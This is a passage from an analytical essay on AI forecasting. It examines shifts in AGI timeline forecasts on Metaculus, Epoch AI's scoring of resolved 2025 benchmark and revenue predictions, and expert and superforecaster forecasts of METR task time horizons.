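Comparisons between forecasters run into the same difficulty. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their AGI dates during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. To see whether others had done the same, it applied one definition to several forecasters' dates: AI that can automate most purely cognitive labour. It concedes that for some of them this is "a bit of a stretch". The direction in which each person moved is still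 informative even if their definitions differ, but the gap between two people's dates is much harder to interpret.

### Why Metaculus's date moved later while models improved

By July 2026, Metaculus's median date for "weakly general AI" had moved from April 2027 to August 2028, even though benchmark scores had risen. One explanation is that forecasters were predicting when AI would meet the question's exact wording, which includes an old Atari game and a Loebner-style Turing test, more than when the capability would arrive.

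A forecast date can move later even as forecasters become more optimistic about the technology. Suppose they first think there is a 70% chance that a capable enough system will exist by the end of 2027, and a 75% chance that such a system would be tested and accepted under the question's terms. The chance that the question resolves by then is about 53%. A year later, better models have raised the first probability to 90%, but nobody has organised the tests, so the second has fallen to 50%. The combined chance is now 45%, and the median date has moved past the end of 2027.

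A weakness of the explanation is that the question's terms date a success to the day someone first publicly described the system, so a delay in testing doesn't by itself make the date later. Forecasters who know this rule and still give a later date would have to believe that today's models will never be tested or would fail part of the test.

The forecast date for an open question also moves later as time passes without success. If forecasters assign the same chance of success to each month, every month without success moves the median one month later. This drift could account for the whole 16-month change only if the two readings were about 16 months apart.

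By October 2026 the median forecast had moved to September 2027, 11 months earlier than the July median. The terms had not changed since July, but a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had appeared. This is some evidence against the idea that forecasters cared only about the wording, because a stronger model should then have made little difference.

The change in the forecast between July and October may have had more than one cause. Astra's launch started a public argument about whether AGI had arrived, which may have made forecasters think that somebody would run the tests, or that a developer would make the "confident credible statement" the terms allow. The people who forecast in October may also not be the ones who forecast in July.

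Metaculus could separate the effect of the question's wording from forecasters' beliefs about AI capabilities by asking the same forecasters two questions: when a system will exist that would pass if someone tested it, and when the original question will resolve. If the first date moved earlier and the second didn't change, the wording would be responsible for the difference. Without both questions, a change in the median doesn't show that forecasters have changed their beliefs about AI capabilities.

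### What cleanly resolved questions make it possible to learn

Forecasters learn more from questions whose outcome hardly anyone disputes. The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed had several such questions, although multiple attempts complicate the coding score.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
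| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Because the outcomes were definite, Epoch AI could look for the causes of each error. On Cybench, some participants misjudged the technology because they had not extended the existing trend. Others misjudged what companies would publish, expecting them to withhold scores that would make their models look dangerous.

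The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Participants might have confused annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, with total revenue for 2025. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full-year total and 22 were vague. Confusion was therefore probably not the main cause of the error.

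The starting figure was also out of date, since revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Scaling up the median forecast to correct for this gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly half of the proportional error. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8 times in one year, which hardly anyone expected. A forecaster can learn from this to check the age of the baseline and to allow for faster revenue growth.

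The questions about OpenAI's risk levels were harder to resolve because they depended on how the company classified its own models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose, for a Brier score of 0.26. Participants had also given a 40% chance that the persuasion level would rise, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework, so the survey left that question out of the score. Counting it as "no" would have improved the score to 0.23, and counting it as "yes" would have worsened it to 0.28, without any new evidence about how persuasive AI had become.

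Even a clear outcome may not change a long-range forecast. In Epoch AI's comparison, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores but were about as accurate overall as the others. That means the year's results were about as likely under short timelines as under long ones, so they should hardly move anyone from one group to the other. Epoch AI adds that people can agree about next year's scores and still differ by decades on HLMI, because some of them think benchmarks are weak evidence of progress towards it.

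*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a forecast that can soon be scored. In spring 2026, the institute asked a panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The starting value on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 3 among the public.

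The experts' answer implies that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. If it doubles every four months instead, it will exceed six hours by the end of December. The difference is large enough that the experts could learn a good deal about their assumptions from one result. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so anyone scoring the forecasts should check which participants could have seen that result before answering.

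The same experts were asked when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours, and their median answer was 2030. At their own rate of one doubling every seven months, it would go from 3.4 hours to eight by about September 2027. For it to take until 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to roughly two and a half to three years. Some experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or doubt that METR will be able to measure such long tasks. People may also answer differently when asked how many hours the horizon will reach by a given date than when asked when it will reach a given number of hours, as they do when asked about tasks rather than occupations.
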